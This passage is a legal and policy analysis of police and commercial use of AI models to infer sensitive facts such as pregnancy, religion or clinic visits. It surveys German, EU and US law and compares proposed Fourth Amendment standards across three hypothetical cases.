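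This scale answers the objection that detectives have always drawn inferences. A detective who reads one woman's posts falls outside the rules on automated analysis, and software that only saves him time falls in the last row. Asking a model which women in a town are pregnant belongs in the first row, because it produces especially private information about people whom the police have no reason to investigate. The police would need specific facts pointing to a danger to someone's life or to something similarly important.

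The judgment concerned police files, so she would also have to show that the right covers public posts. In a 2008 ruling on secret searches of computers, the same court said that officials are generally allowed to read what anyone can read online, but that deliberately compiling, storing and evaluating such material could interfere with the right if it particularly endangers someone's personality. Running a year of posts through a model to predict a pregnancy seems to fit that description well.

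### Laws since the judgment

The judgment did not stop the spread of the software. *Neues Spiel, neues Glück* (Bäuerle, 2026) describes a wave of new state and federal legislation since 2023. It also notes that in almost three dozen earlier rulings on security agencies' information powers, the judges had likewise demanded improvements without rejecting the power altogether. A legislature that loses in court can therefore pass a revised law, which opponents then have to challenge separately.

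Hesse revised its law in 2023. Under the judgment, a state that wants to use analysis before there is an identifiable danger must expressly rule out self-learning systems. But Hesse lifted restrictions on AI in December 2024, according to *Stellungnahme des Chaos Computer Clubs an das Bundesverfassungsgericht zur automatisierten Datenanalyse* (Kurz, Leibfarth and Marx, 2026), a submission to the court from a German hackers' association. The submission cites reporting that the police use the system about 15,000 times a year, which gives little reason to think the judgment reduced its use. According to the same reporting, Hesse hid some results from officers but kept processing the same data.

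Kurz and colleagues also object that the law requires the police to log who uses the system but not what the software does with the data, so the police, a court or a data protection officer could not reconstruct how the system had connected someone to a crime. The law bars a direct connection to online services but does not limit the internet data that officers may import. Psychiatric hospitals must report some patients to the police, so health records can enter the system.

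The civil rights group GFF, which organized the first challenge, filed another against Hesse in June 2024. GFF's *Hesse pushes the boundaries of big data analysis* argues that legislators left most of the important rules to the police, who can change them without public debate. According to GFF's *Information and resources on automated data analysis*, that case is still pending, as is a July 2025 complaint against Bavaria, whose police had used Palantir's software for at least a year without a legal basis. In February 2026, the judges declined to hear a third complaint, against North Rhine-Westphalia, which had amended its law a few months earlier.

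Saxony has also passed a law on automated data analysis, and Berlin's Left and Green parties have challenged Berlin's law in the state's constitutional court, according to netzpolitik.org's *Automatisierte Datenanalyse*. The federal government wants similar powers for its own police. Its bill for the Federal Criminal Police Office, published by the Bundestag, describes automated analysis as central to handling growing volumes of data. Opinions at a parliamentary hearing on September 21, 2026 ranged from approval to complete rejection, according to the Bundestag's *Geteiltes Echo zur Stärkung digitaler Ermittlungsbefugnisse* (2026). Köver (2026), in *Sachverständige halten Gesetzentwürfe für verfassungswidrig*, reports that experts there considered the bills unconstitutional. The powers were still only planned as of October 20.

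Bergemann and Kinz (2026), in *Die Analyse vergisst nichts*, find it hard to understand why legislators make so little use of the options the judges gave them, especially the choice of which data to include. One explanation is that more data makes the software more useful to the police, and a state risks little by passing a broad law. The Hesse complaint has been pending for more than two years, and the police have used the system throughout. People rarely learn that software has analyzed their data, so few can challenge a particular use. According to the think tank interface, the intelligence services still have no specific statutory rules for automated analysis.

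### A partner's name and a pharmacy order

European Union law mainly regulates the data from which someone could draw an inference. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bars organizations from processing certain sensitive data, including data about health, religion, politics and sexual orientation, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies.

In case C-184/20, *OT v. Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022), the head of a publicly funded Lithuanian organization refused to file a declaration of private interests, parts of which would have been published online, including his partner's name. The GDPR doesn't list names as sensitive data, but readers can often tell from a partner's name whether a couple is of the same sex. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that data count as sensitive if they can reveal sexual orientation through "an intellectual operation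 involving comparison or deduction". It reasoned that a narrower reading would defeat the purpose of giving such facts extra protection.

Later rulings extended this approach. In *Meta Platforms v. Bundeskartellamt* (2023), a case about Facebook's records of visits to other websites, the court said that it does not matter whether the revealed information is correct or whether the company wanted it. This would protect healthy people whom a model wrongly flags as ill. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), the court held that orders for nonprescription medicines are health data even though the customer may be buying for someone else. The court's adviser, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, had recommended the opposite because he considered the link to any one person's health too uncertain.

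The woman's posts could qualify as health data under these rulings, since a reader could deduce a pregnancy from them. A retailer in Europe would then need an exception before analyzing them, and would probably rely on the one for data that a person has "manifestly made public". That exception raises the same question as the American rule on knowing exposure. The *Meta* ruling favors the woman, since it requires a clear choice to make the data public. In *Schrems v. Meta* (2024), the judges added that a man who had mentioned his sexual orientation at a public event had not by doing so allowed Facebook to use other data about it for advertising, and the woman had not even mentioned her pregnancy.

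A separate directive from 2016, rather than the GDPR, covers police work against crime. It allows the police to process sensitive data only when strictly necessary, and only if a law authorizes it, it protects a vital interest, or the person has manifestly made the data public. The directive defines sensitive data in nearly the same words as the GDPR, so the Lithuanian ruling probably applies to it too. A French or Polish police department that screened every woman's posts out of curiosity would struggle to show that this was strictly necessary. Data protection authorities can investigate without waiting for a criminal trial, which gives the women a remedy that American law lacks.

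The European Commission considered reversing the broad reading. A draft of its "digital omnibus", a package of changes to EU technology law, leaked in November 2025. It would have protected only data that directly reveal a sensitive fact, so posts about iron-rich food would no longer have qualified. The Commission dropped this change from the proposal it published on November 19, 2025, but included a new exception for sensitive data that remain in the material companies use to develop AI.

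### The AI Act's bans on inferences

The EU's AI Act forbids some inferences outright. These bans have applied since February 2, 2025:

| Banned use of AI | Main limits and exceptions |
|---|---|
| Sorting individuals by biometric data, such as their faces, to infer race, political opinions, union membership, religion or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation | Does not cover labeling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric data, or categorizing such data in law enforcement |
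| Predicting that someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits | Police may use AI to support a human assessment based on verifiable facts linked to a crime |
| Inferring emotions from biometric data at work or in education | Medical and safety uses are allowed; police interviews are outside the ban |

The police exception to the first ban is hard to interpret. A broad reading would let officers use software to infer a suspect's religion from his face, which is much of what the ban is meant to prevent. The Act's introductory text gives the milder example of sorting images by hair or eye color. A court that followed this example would let the police look for a red-haired suspect but not for people who appear to be Muslim. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for national security, an area where governments may most want to make such inferences.

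The first ban does not cover the pregnancy prediction, because its list does not include health and ordinary written posts are not biometric data. The limit to biometric data also matters for traits that are on the list. The ban prohibits a company from inferring someone's politics from a photograph of their face, but not from their comments about films. Legislators were reacting mainly to cameras and facial recognition, much as the *Kyllo* majority was reacting to thermal imagers.

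Companies that break the bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. Each country decides whether its public authorities can be fined. Only weaker rules apply to most police analysis. Pfeffer (2026), in *Die neue DNA des Polizeirechts*, says that police analysis tools regularly count as high-risk AI under the Act. The Act requires safeguards such as human oversight for high-risk AI but does not forbid the inference.

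### American state laws and the companies they bind

California's Consumer Privacy Act defines personal information to include inferences that a business draws to create a profile of someone's characteristics, preferences or behavior. In a March 2022 opinion, Attorney General Rob Bonta concluded that people who ask a business what it knows about them are entitled to see these inferences, whether the business drew them itself or bought them. He concluded that this applies even to inferences based on public records that the business would not have to disclose. Businesses can keep their algorithms secret as long as they disclose the results.

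Under this opinion, a retailer that had predicted the woman's pregnancy would have to tell her if she asked. But it would not need her permission to make the prediction, and her right to delete covers only information the retailer collected from her, not the prediction. Data brokers face a stricter rule. Since August 2026, Californians have been able to use a single state website to make registered brokers delete their data, including inferences. If the woman used it, the police might not be able to buy an "Expectant Parent" label for her.

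Washington and Colorado regulate the act of inferring more directly. Washington's My Health My Data Act (2023) protects health information that a company derives from other data, including through machine learning. A company generally needs consent to collect such information unless it is necessary for something the customer requested, and customers can sue over violations. A company's prediction that the woman is pregnant would be health data, even though her posts about food would not be by themselves. In Colorado, companies need consent for inferences that they use to indicate traits such as health, religion or sexual orientation. In an example from the state's rules, location coordinates that may not be sensitive by themselves become sensitive if a company uses them to infer that someone visited a mosque and is therefore Muslim. Only public prosecutors can enforce Colorado's law.

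These laws would do little to restrict the police department in the example. California's statute covers only businesses that are above a certain size or trade heavily in data. Washington's exempts government agencies and contractors that process health data for them, so a police department could hire a company to make the prediction. Montana, a partial exception, barred its government agencies in 2025 from buying several kinds of data, including sensitive data, without a warrant or similar authorization. Police there could still make the prediction themselves from public posts.

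### If almost any data can be sensitive

The most common objection to the European approach is that a good enough model can deduce something sensitive from almost anything. In *Data Is What Data Does* (2024), the law professor Daniel Solove argues that giving special protection to certain kinds of data is therefore unworkable. He would regulate according to how organizations use data and the harm or risk this creates.

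The evidence on AI inference supports the first part of his argument, since it suggests that ordinary websites hold sensitive data about nearly everyone. Taken literally, the Lithuanian ruling would require most of these sites to get explicit consent or rely on another exception. Authorities cannot enforce that everywhere, so they have to choose whom to pursue. Companies also can't easily tell whether they are complying.

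The Court of Justice has also not said, in *Lindenapotheke* or elsewhere, how probable a deduction must be, though a pharmacy order may reveal much more about the buyer's health than a single remark in a post. A court could limit the rule to data that make a sensitive fact substantially more likely, but it would have to reassess the same data as models improved.

Colorado avoids much of this problem by waiting until a company uses an inference. A shop that sells iron tablets needs no special consent until it tries to work out who is pregnant. But this is difficult to prove. A model that chooses which customers see advertisements for prams can learn to pick out pregnant women without producing the word "pregnant". The shop could truthfully say that it had no record of anyone's pregnancy, and a regulator would have to test the model to show that it was relying on an inference about pregnancy.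 Under the European rule, the regulator would only have to show what the data could reveal.

The German approach depends less on sorting data into sensitive and ordinary kinds. Running the software is already an interference, and the judges then consider what it can find out, about how many people, and with how many errors. Police could still use simple tools for routine work, but a search of every woman's posts would need a very strong justification. Officers may not know which row of the table applies until a court has examined the software. The judges tried to reduce this uncertainty by requiring legislators to specify the permitted data and methods in advance, but critics say Hesse has not followed that part of the judgment.

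## Proposed standards for inferential surveillance

Inferential surveillance means learning a fact about a person by deducing it from other data, without observing it or being told it. German judges have worked out rules for police software that does this. American judges have not, and the state laws that restrict inference do little to bind the police. Legal scholars have proposed standards that could fill the gap, but most of them were thinking about cameras, phone records or data brokers. Three cases help to show what their rules would do about a deduction:

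- Case A: out of curiosity, the police run a model on one woman's public posts, and it infers that she is pregnant.
- Case B: the police combine a month of plate-reader sightings with phone locations bought from a broker, and a model infers that a driver has been attending a clinic.
- Case C: the police run a model on the public posts of everyone in a city and get a list of likely members of a religious group.

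Some of these inferences will be wrong. Suppose 5,000 of the 500,000 people in case C belong to the group. A model that finds 80% of the members and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else will list 4,000 members and 9,900 non-members. A good standard should settle whether the police have intruded on those 9,900 people too. Officers should be able to tell in advance whether the standard applies, and it should keep working as models improve and leave detectives free to read and think.

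### Inferences as "effects"

The Fourth Amendment protects "persons, houses, papers, and effects", and effects are roughly a person's belongings. Tanner argues that AI inferences should count as effects. In her framework, the government conducts a search when it acquires detailed behavioral data or a model's outputs, even if it gets them through a private company. She is responding to government purchases from data brokers and to microtargeting, which uses predictions about people to decide what political information they see. She also wants judges to consider harm to democracy when deciding whether a search was reasonable.

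Her framework fits case B best. Buying the phone data would be a search, and so would buying a finished prediction that the driver had visited a clinic. In case C, the list is a model output, and the harm to religious and political life would count against the police. Case A is harder because the department's own software produces the prediction. A judge could say the police acquired the prediction when the model ran, since they did not have it before, but nobody gave it to them.

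It is also unclear why the prediction would belong to the woman. Justice Gorsuch treated Okello Chatrie's location log as property that Chatrie could edit, export and delete, but the woman doesn't know the prediction exists. As *Your Digital Doppelgänger* (2026) says of companies' predictions, "[t]he raw data came from you, but the conclusion did not". The article suggests that this should not settle the matter, because companies make money from such conclusions. But those profits show only that a prediction is valuable, and the company that made it has the more obvious claim to own it.

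Even if the prediction belonged to her, a court would have to find that the police searched it. *The Two Tests of Search Law* (2025) describes how courts disagree about what *Jones*, the GPS tracking case, requires. Some look to property and tort law, which could cover electronic trespasses such as tampering with a computer. Others ask only whether the government physically intruded on a protected thing. Using a model to analyze public posts involves neither an electronic trespass nor a physical intrusion.

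The proposal handles errors well, because a prediction about the woman would be one of her effects whether or not it was true. It would also outlast today's models, since it doesn't depend on their accuracy. But "model outputs" is a broad category that could include the characters a plate reader extracts from a photograph, or a translation of a foreign-language post. A court would have to limit the rule to predictions about people, and probably to sensitive predictions, to leave routine police work alone.

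### Facts that once required an intrusion

The *Kyllo* ruling on thermal imagers covers details of a home that "would previously have been unknowable without physical intrusion" (quoted in Kerr's 2004 article *The Fourth Amendment and New Technologies*). A court could turn this into a general test of a model's output by asking whether officials could once have learned the same fact only by intruding on someone, regardless of whether the model sensed anything. *A Roadmap To Warrantless Surveillance* (2026), a student article, proposes a similar standard of "revelatory power", which would judge a dataset by what it discloses instead of by how many days it covers.

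Kerr's equilibrium-adjustment theory explains why a court might want such a test. In *An Equilibrium-Adjustment Theory of the Fourth Amendment*, Kerr (2011) imagines a "Year Zero" without any technology and argues that the Supreme Court has tried to preserve that year's balance of power between police and citizens. The justices tighten the rules when a new tool greatly expands what the police can do and loosen them when one helps criminals hide. Kerr defends this practice because it preserves the law's original function as the facts change, and because judges who disagree about much else can agree on restoring a familiar balance. The theory does not commit him to an output test, and he applies it sparingly.

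Under an output test, case A would probably not be a search. Friends and neighbors could often tell that a woman was pregnant, and an official could learn it from them. The result might differ if the model detected the pregnancy in its first weeks, when perhaps only her diary or doctor could have revealed it. She also gets little help from the theory, because an official could always have read one woman's published writing.

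Case B is stronger. An official could once have watched the driver enter the clinic, but he would have seen only the visits made after he began watching. To learn about last month's visits, he would have needed a witness or the clinic's own records. The model lets the police learn about past visits that they could not reliably have discovered without intruding on something private.

In case C, the test and Kerr's theory may give different answers. Anyone could watch a family walk to its place of worship, so a judge who considered one person at a time would find no search. But no government in 1791 could have learned how everyone in a large city worshipped, including people who prayed only at home, without a huge number of informants. Under Kerr's theory, a judge could respond to that change of scale.

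Both approaches require judges to guess what officials could have found out long ago. Tokson, reviewing Kerr's book in *Fourth Amendment Anti-Theory*, argues that the theory can justify almost any result because a court can either apply an old rule by analogy or adjust it. His example is *Carpenter*, which protected a week of phone-location records. Kerr accepts that letting police follow people digitally around the clock would greatly expand their power, but thinks the Court decided the case wrongly because the records weren't precise enough. Tokson notes that Kerr does not say how precise they would need to be.

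Timing is another difficulty. Kerr argues that adjustment works only if judges wait until they understand a technology and its effects. That was reasonable advice about the telephone, but a court that waited for language models to stabilize might wait indefinitely.

The output test also handles errors badly if judges take it literally. Police learn no fact from a false prediction, so they learn nothing that would once have required an intrusion. A court could avoid this problem by asking what kind of fact the police were looking for. The 9,900 people wrongly listed in case C would then have the same claim as the 4,000 members.

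### Weighing several factors

The justices in *Carpenter* gave several reasons for protecting phone-location records but did not turn them into a test. Tokson and Ohm (2022), in *Carpenter Should Replace Katz in Fourth Amendment Law*, argue that courts should turn those reasons into one. Judges would consider how revealing the data are, how much the government collected, and whether the person disclosed them voluntarily. Tokson and Ohm expect judges to disagree less about these questions than about which expectations of privacy are reasonable. They also think the test fits the Amendment's history better, because it restricts the government's power to gather information, even information people have shared with someone else.

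Lower courts had already moved in this direction. Tokson and Ohm report that 129 decisions through March 2021 discussed at least one *Carpenter* factor. Of these, 116 mentioned the amount of data, 93 how revealing it was and 61 whether the disclosure was voluntary. In *United States v. Tolbert*, for example, the court refused to protect subscriber information, connection logs and a list of friends from two AOL accounts. The court, which did not cite *Katz*, found that the information was limited and not intimate and that Tolbert had generated it voluntarily.

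Case B would probably be a search under this test, because a month of locations is revealing and few app users knowingly agree to the sale of their data. Case A is uncertain. A year of posts is a lot of material, but the woman published it voluntarily, and how revealing it is depends on whether the judge counts what a model can deduce. Tokson would not let any one factor decide the case, so her choice to post would not automatically defeat her claim. But he does not say how much weight each factor should get, so two careful judges could reach opposite results.

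Case C shows a gap in the test. A model might need only five posts from each person, but it would process 2.5 million posts across the city. Tokson and Ohm note that the justices in *Carpenter* also mentioned how many people the surveillance could affect. That consideration has appeared less often in later decisions and is not one of the three factors.

*Chatrie* has since made the amount of data less important, at least for phone locations. This helps the test remain useful as models improve and need less data to reach the same conclusion. It also makes the other two factors more important.

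Supporters of this approach disagree about which factors to weigh. The Brennan Center for Justice counts five in *Carpenter*, including the cost of getting the data and how far back the data let the police look. *A Third-Party Doctrine for Digital Metadata* proposes a broader balancing of interests that considers whether sensitive facts can be reliably derived from the data. Weighing reliability makes sense if the aim is to keep secrets, but it gives people less protection against less accurate models. For example, a department that had wrongly listed 9,900 people could argue that its software revealed very little about anyone.

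Yoo and Jagasia offer a checklist instead of a rule. They find that the justices consider four kinds of evidence: how the police behaved, how the defendant behaved, how sensitive the information was and how the surveillance affects society. The first three bear on whether there was a search and the fourth on whether it was reasonable. In case A, the sensitivity of the information favors the woman, but her own conduct favors the police. In case C, the police's scan of a whole city also favors the residents, since the justices have sometimes considered whether a practice would permit dragnets. If members of the group stopped posting to avoid the list, a court could count that among the harms to society.

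But the checklist gives a judge no way to decide when the evidence conflicts. Yoo and Jagasia accept this, explaining that a description of what courts do cannot establish what they should do. Jagasia leads privacy engineering at Palantir, which sells analysis software to police, though both say their views are their own. Their article is useful for predicting which facts a court will ask about, but much less useful to an officer deciding whether to run the model.

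### Rummaging

In a 2024 article, the law professor Andrew Guthrie Ferguson proposes a test that courts could use alongside *Katz* and trespass. It asks whether police are seeking "otherwise secured information in an unparticularized or overbroad manner". If they are, he would call this rummaging and treat it as both a search and an unreasonable one. A court would therefore answer the two usual questions at once, and could find a violation even if the police had a warrant. He identifies four harms that the test should prevent:

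- officials getting arbitrary, general powers to search;
- searches spreading beyond their original justification;
- intrusions on protected interests, such as the security of homes and papers;
- exposure of embarrassing private information.

Ferguson bases the test on the history of the Amendment, including two English cases from the 1760s. Agents of the Crown searched the homes of John Wilkes and John Entick for proof that they had written publications attacking the government. In Wilkes's house, they broke open locks and filled a sack with papers. Both men sued and won. The court in Wilkes's case worried that a slight alteration could make innocent papers look criminal.

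In both cases, the agents wanted to find out who had written something. A model might now do this by comparing the publication with a suspect's other writing, without anyone entering a house. The history therefore applies well to deanonymization, and it shows that the founders' generation objected to more than forced entry.

Case C is the closest of the three to a general warrant, because the police have no suspect and examine everyone. But the words "otherwise secured" may exclude it, since the posts are public. The residents could reply that the secured information is their religion, which they never mentioned. Ferguson's examples give this reply some support. He applies the test to cameras that record the front of a house for a year, even though passersby can see it too, so he presumably thinks information can be secured without being hidden from view.

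Case B would probably be rummaging if the police took a month of movements without a specific reason to want all of them. Case A probably would not be, because the police asked one question about one person. They had no good reason to ask it, and Ferguson wants to prevent that kind of arbitrary power, but his test is mainly about searches that are too broad.

The test handles false inferences well, because rummaging is wrong even if the officers find nothing. It should also still work as models improve. An officer would easily recognize case C as overbroad, but might find it hard to tell whether running a model on 40 members of a suspected gang was narrow enough.

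### Judging the government's power

Other scholars think the main purpose of the Fourth Amendment is to prevent oppressive government, with privacy as one means of doing so. *The Authoritarian Risks of AI Surveillance* (Tokson 2025) applies this view to AI. Tokson argues that automated policing lets a few people control a large population, because it costs little and needs few employees. It also leaves fewer employees who could refuse orders or tell journalists about abuses. When South Korea's president declared martial law in 2024 and sent troops to the National Assembly, the soldiers did not fire on the staff who blocked the doors. Tokson thinks automated systems would have obeyed orders.

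The same reasoning applies to lists. A department would need many officers to compile the list in case C by hand, and some might object or warn the people on it. With a model, one official could compile it alone. Tokson describes phone apps that some Uyghurs in Xinjiang, China, have to install, which alert the police when they detect Arabic script or verses from the Quran, but the city in case C would not have to install anything.

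Tokson proposes that judges assume the police will use an AI system everywhere and aggressively. He would then require judicial oversight, though not always a warrant. For camera networks, he suggests letting officers review footage after someone reports a crime, if they look only at the people or places obviously involved. Courts or legislatures could limit this review to serious crimes and prohibit software-generated crime reports. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Anti-Authoritarian Fourth Amendment*, he adds that judges should consider whether civilians have meaningful oversight of such programs.

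A court that applied these conditions to text would reject case C, because there is no crime for the police to investigate. It would probably reject case A too. The judge would assume widespread use and consider every officer who might be curious about any woman, so the police could not defend the practice by saying they had examined only one account. This partly avoids a problem for the mosaic theory, which is deciding how many small runs add up to a large one.

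The result in case B depends on what the police are investigating. If someone had attacked a nurse at the clinic, the police could look for cars that were there at the time, but they could not examine a month of one patient's visits. If the state treated abortion as a serious crime, the same conditions could let the police look for patients after a report, because the protection offered by a rule based on the seriousness of the crime depends on which acts the state treats as serious crimes.

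In *Fourth Amendment Anti-Theory*, Tokson also applies the approach to anonymous speech, suggesting that the government should have to document some suspicion of a crime before it gets the name behind an online account. A name reveals little by itself, so a privacy test might not cover the request. But Tokson notes that the Department of Homeland Security recently sent hundreds of such requests about accounts that had criticized Immigration and Customs Enforcement or reported where its agents were. His rule would also have to cover identification by a model, or the department could use a model instead of asking the company for the name.

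Judges may be reluctant to assume the worst about a technology. Judge Lewis, for example, refused to speculate about the future of license plate readers. Assuming the worst would also cover ordinary tools, since even a search engine would be oppressive if officials used it aggressively on everyone. Courts would need a way to separate dangerous systems from ordinary ones. A useful sign might be whether the software produces sensitive facts about people the police have no reason to suspect.

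### Less suspicion for smaller searches

Courts may hesitate to call a practice a search because they would then usually have to require a warrant. To address this, Brazeal's *Mass Seizure and Mass Search* (2020) proposes requiring reasonable suspicion for less invasive digital searches and a warrant for more invasive ones. The proposal follows *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), in which the Supreme Court let police briefly stop someone on reasonable suspicion, which requires specific facts but less evidence than probable cause. An arrest still required probable cause.

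The lower standard partly answers the objection that police need inferences to establish probable cause. Brazeal points out that investigators of hacking or financial crime often need records before they have enough evidence for a warrant. Under his approach, they could get some of these records by showing specific grounds for suspicion.

Brazeal adds a second rule for programs that collect information about large numbers of people. A judge would assess the whole program, as the Supreme Court did in *Illinois v. Lidster* (2004), where it allowed police to stop drivers briefly at a highway checkpoint without suspecting any of them. He thinks courts need both rules. If they required reasonable suspicion for everyone, a valuable counterterrorism program would always fail. If they reviewed whole programs but otherwise kept requiring warrants, ordinary investigations would suffer.

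In case A, an officer could run the model only if he had specific grounds to connect the woman's pregnancy with a crime. In case B, the phone data would probably require a warrant because of *Chatrie*. In case C, a judge would weigh the program's benefit against its intrusion, and should reject a list of believers made without evidence of any threat. Brazeal notes that programs like this often also raise equal protection problems.

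This approach can handle false inferences, because a court asks what the officer knew before the model ran. But courts would have to revisit their decisions as models improved, since an improved model might move from the lower tier to the higher one. Officers would also struggle to know which tier applied until courts had decided the common cases.

*Terry* is a mixed precedent, too. An officer who stops someone on reasonable suspicion usually does so without asking a judge first. If courts copied that, the lower tier would lose a judge's prior review, which is the main protection warrants are meant to provide. Police could also use one weak prediction to justify running the next. Brazeal responds to critics of *Terry* that the realistic alternative is no constitutional limit on most digital surveillance. That is a good answer for case A, where the woman currently has almost no protection,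 but a weaker one for phone records, now that *Chatrie* has made obtaining them a search.

### Limits on what the police do with the answer

A court could also let the police run the model but restrict how they use the result. Kerr has proposed such a rule for computer searches, and Tokson, in *Fourth Amendment Anti-Theory*, considers it one of the best parts of Kerr's book. Evidence may be anywhere on a hard drive, so a warrant can't easily tell officers where to look. Kerr would let them search the whole drive for evidence of the crime named in the warrant, but would bar prosecutors from using evidence of other crimes that the officers came across. Some courts have instead told officers in advance which parts of a drive they may search, while others have set no limits.

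The equivalent for inference would let police use a prediction only for the investigation that justified it. In case B, officers looking for a witness to a robbery near the clinic could not use the driver's visits to prosecute her for something else. The limit would remain useful as models improved, because it wouldn't depend on how much a model could reveal. It would also interfere very little with ordinary detective work.

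Kerr's version would not help in cases A and C, because it applies only to evidence in court. The woman faces no charge, and a city that wants a list of believers may never intend to prosecute them. A stronger rule would forbid officers to act on the prediction in any way, which is close to the German requirement that the state justify each new purpose. It could prevent the police from visiting someone who was wrongly flagged. But officials could still learn private facts, or think they had, and a person can rarely prove that an officer stopped her car because of a prediction rather than a broken taillight.

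Limits on use work best together with a rule about when the police may run the model. They also require a record of each question put to the model and its purpose, so that a judge can check whether the use matched that purpose.

### Leaving the line to legislatures

Kerr argued in *The Fourth Amendment and New Technologies* that courts should be cautious while a technology is changing and give weight to the advantages of privacy statutes. He summarized the argument in a blog post, *Solove v. Kerr on the Fourth Amendment and New Technologies*, saying that Congress would probably write better and more balanced rules than judges. Daniel Solove disagreed, and has since proposed regulating data according to its use and risk.

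*Chatrie* illustrates Kerr's point. The robbery took place in 2019, and by the time the Supreme Court ruled in 2026, Google had moved the records onto users' own phones. The justices could consider only the technology and facts of that case. A legislature doesn't have to wait for a defendant to challenge a search. It can hear from engineers, police departments and people whom software has wrongly flagged, then write separate rules for purchases, public posts and storage, and change any that work badly.

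A statute can also avoid the problem that defeats most constitutional arguments in case A, because legislators don't have to decide whether a model's prediction is a search. They could require police to get a court order before predicting listed traits, including pregnancy, religion and health. They could ban the list in case C outright and, for case B, ban the purchase of location data. Officers could read these rules and know what they required. Legislators could also let people sue, which would help the woman more than a rule about evidence at trial.

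In July 2026, just after *Chatrie*, The Regulatory Review published an essay calling for a federal minimum standard on police use of AI. It cites model legislation for reverse searches, in which police start with a place or keyword and look for suspects. Under that legislation, police would need further judicial approval at each stage, could use the technique only for serious felonies and would have to delete unlawfully collected data. The essay also warns that a proposed federal framework would override state AI laws without setting any minimum standard for police.

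For case B, *The Clocks Are Striking Thirteen*, a student note in the *Texas Law Review*, argues that *Carpenter* cannot protect people from government purchases of data and that Congress must. It discusses the My Body, My Data Act, a bill to protect reproductive health data. *AI Privacy and the Hidden Architecture of Harm from Inference* (Ogbogu 2026), another student essay, would go further and regulate the ability to make sensitive inferences, through broader legal definitions of data and assessments of a system's impact. This approach could apply to a model before anyone used it on a particular person.

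The strongest objection to relying on legislatures is that they often don't act. The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, for example, passed the House in 2024 but never became law. Statutes can also become outdated. Congress wrote the Stored Communications Act in 1986, before most people had heard of the internet, and the act still has a gap that lets brokers sell records to the government.

Legislators may also want the surveillance. A majority may not mind a list of people who belong to an unpopular religion, and a state that punishes abortion has little reason to stop its police from looking for clinic visits. Constitutional rights are meant for these situations. In Germany, Hesse's legislature gave the police very broad powers to analyze data, and a court had to narrow them. Kerr's argument is more convincing about the details of a rule than about whether people should have any protection.

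Courts and legislatures can both regulate inferential surveillance, but judges disagree about how statutes should affect the Fourth Amendment. Kerr, in *The Effect of Legislation on Fourth Amendment Protection*, finds that some courts let statutes influence how they read the Amendment, some let a statute take its place, and some ignore statutes when they interpret it. Kerr favors the third approach. Under it, the constitutional rights of the woman in case A would be the same whether the statute was weak or strong. Lawmakers could also experiment without accidentally changing what the Constitution protects.

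### How the proposals compare

The table shows the likely result in each case. The results for the last two proposals depend heavily on how broadly a court or legislature writes the rule.

| Proposal | A: one woman's pregnancy | B: visits to a clinic | C: a list of believers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferences as effects | A search, if running a model counts as acquiring its output | A search | A search, with harm to democracy counting against it |
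| Facts that once required intrusion | Probably no search | Probably a search | A search only if judges consider scale |
| *Carpenter* factors | Uncertain | Probably a search | Uncertain |
| Rummaging | Probably not | Probably, if the police had no reason to take the whole month | Yes, if an unstated belief counts as secured |
| Anti-authoritarian reading | Not allowed without a crime | Allowed in part, after a report of a serious crime | Not allowed |
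| Graduated suspicion | Requires reasonable suspicion | Probably requires a warrant | Should fail review of the whole program |
| Limits on use | The police may ask but not act on the answer | Only for the crime under investigation | The police may make the list but not act on it |
| Legislation | Can require a court order | Can ban purchases and require a warrant | Can prohibit the list |

Case B is the easiest because the proposals can build on existing law about location records. Commentary since *Chatrie* has also focused on such records. For example, the Washington Examiner's *An AI camera error put a baby at gunpoint* (2026) argues that the decision gives courts a framework for plate-reader databases. The argument is less persuasive for a single sighting because, as Coin Center observes, photographing a visible plate once is almost certainly not a search.

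Cases A and C are difficult for opposite reasons. In case A, the fact is very private, but a patient reader could do most of what the police did. In case C, the police may take only a few posts from each person, and the intrusion comes mostly from the number of people. Measures based on individual facts can miss this. Kerr's approach to data scanning would at least count everything the list exposes to officers, while Bambauer's rule for filtered dragnets would exclude case C because the police did not start with a crime.

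On the four practical questions, the proposals have different strengths:

| Proposal | Can an officer know in advance? | Does it survive better models? | Does it cover false inferences? | Does it spare detective work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inferences as effects | Usually | Yes | Yes | Only if limited to sensitive predictions |
| Facts that once required intrusion | Often not | Yes, if courts don't wait too long | Only if judges look at the question asked | Yes |
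| *Carpenter* factors | Often not | Partly | Doubtful | Mostly |
| Rummaging | In extreme cases | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
| Anti-authoritarian reading | If courts set clear conditions | Yes | Yes | Depends on which tools it covers |
| Graduated suspicion | Once courts have sorted the common cases | If courts revisit the tiers | Yes | If limited to software |
| Limits on use | If the police record their purpose | Yes | If they cover every use | Yes |
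| Legislation | Yes | If lawmakers update it | If it says so | If it says so |

Graduated suspicion, with review of whole programs and a broad limit on use, gives the most sensible results across the three cases. It would stop an officer from running the model out of curiosity without requiring a warrant for every early step in an investigation, and it would treat a citywide list as a program that needs its own justification. But a court would first have to decide that running a model on public posts is a search, and Brazeal's comparison with police stops does not establish that. Kerr's theory could support that conclusion in case C, where the police gain a power they never had, and Tokson's could support it in case A. A legislature could enact the same rules without either theory.
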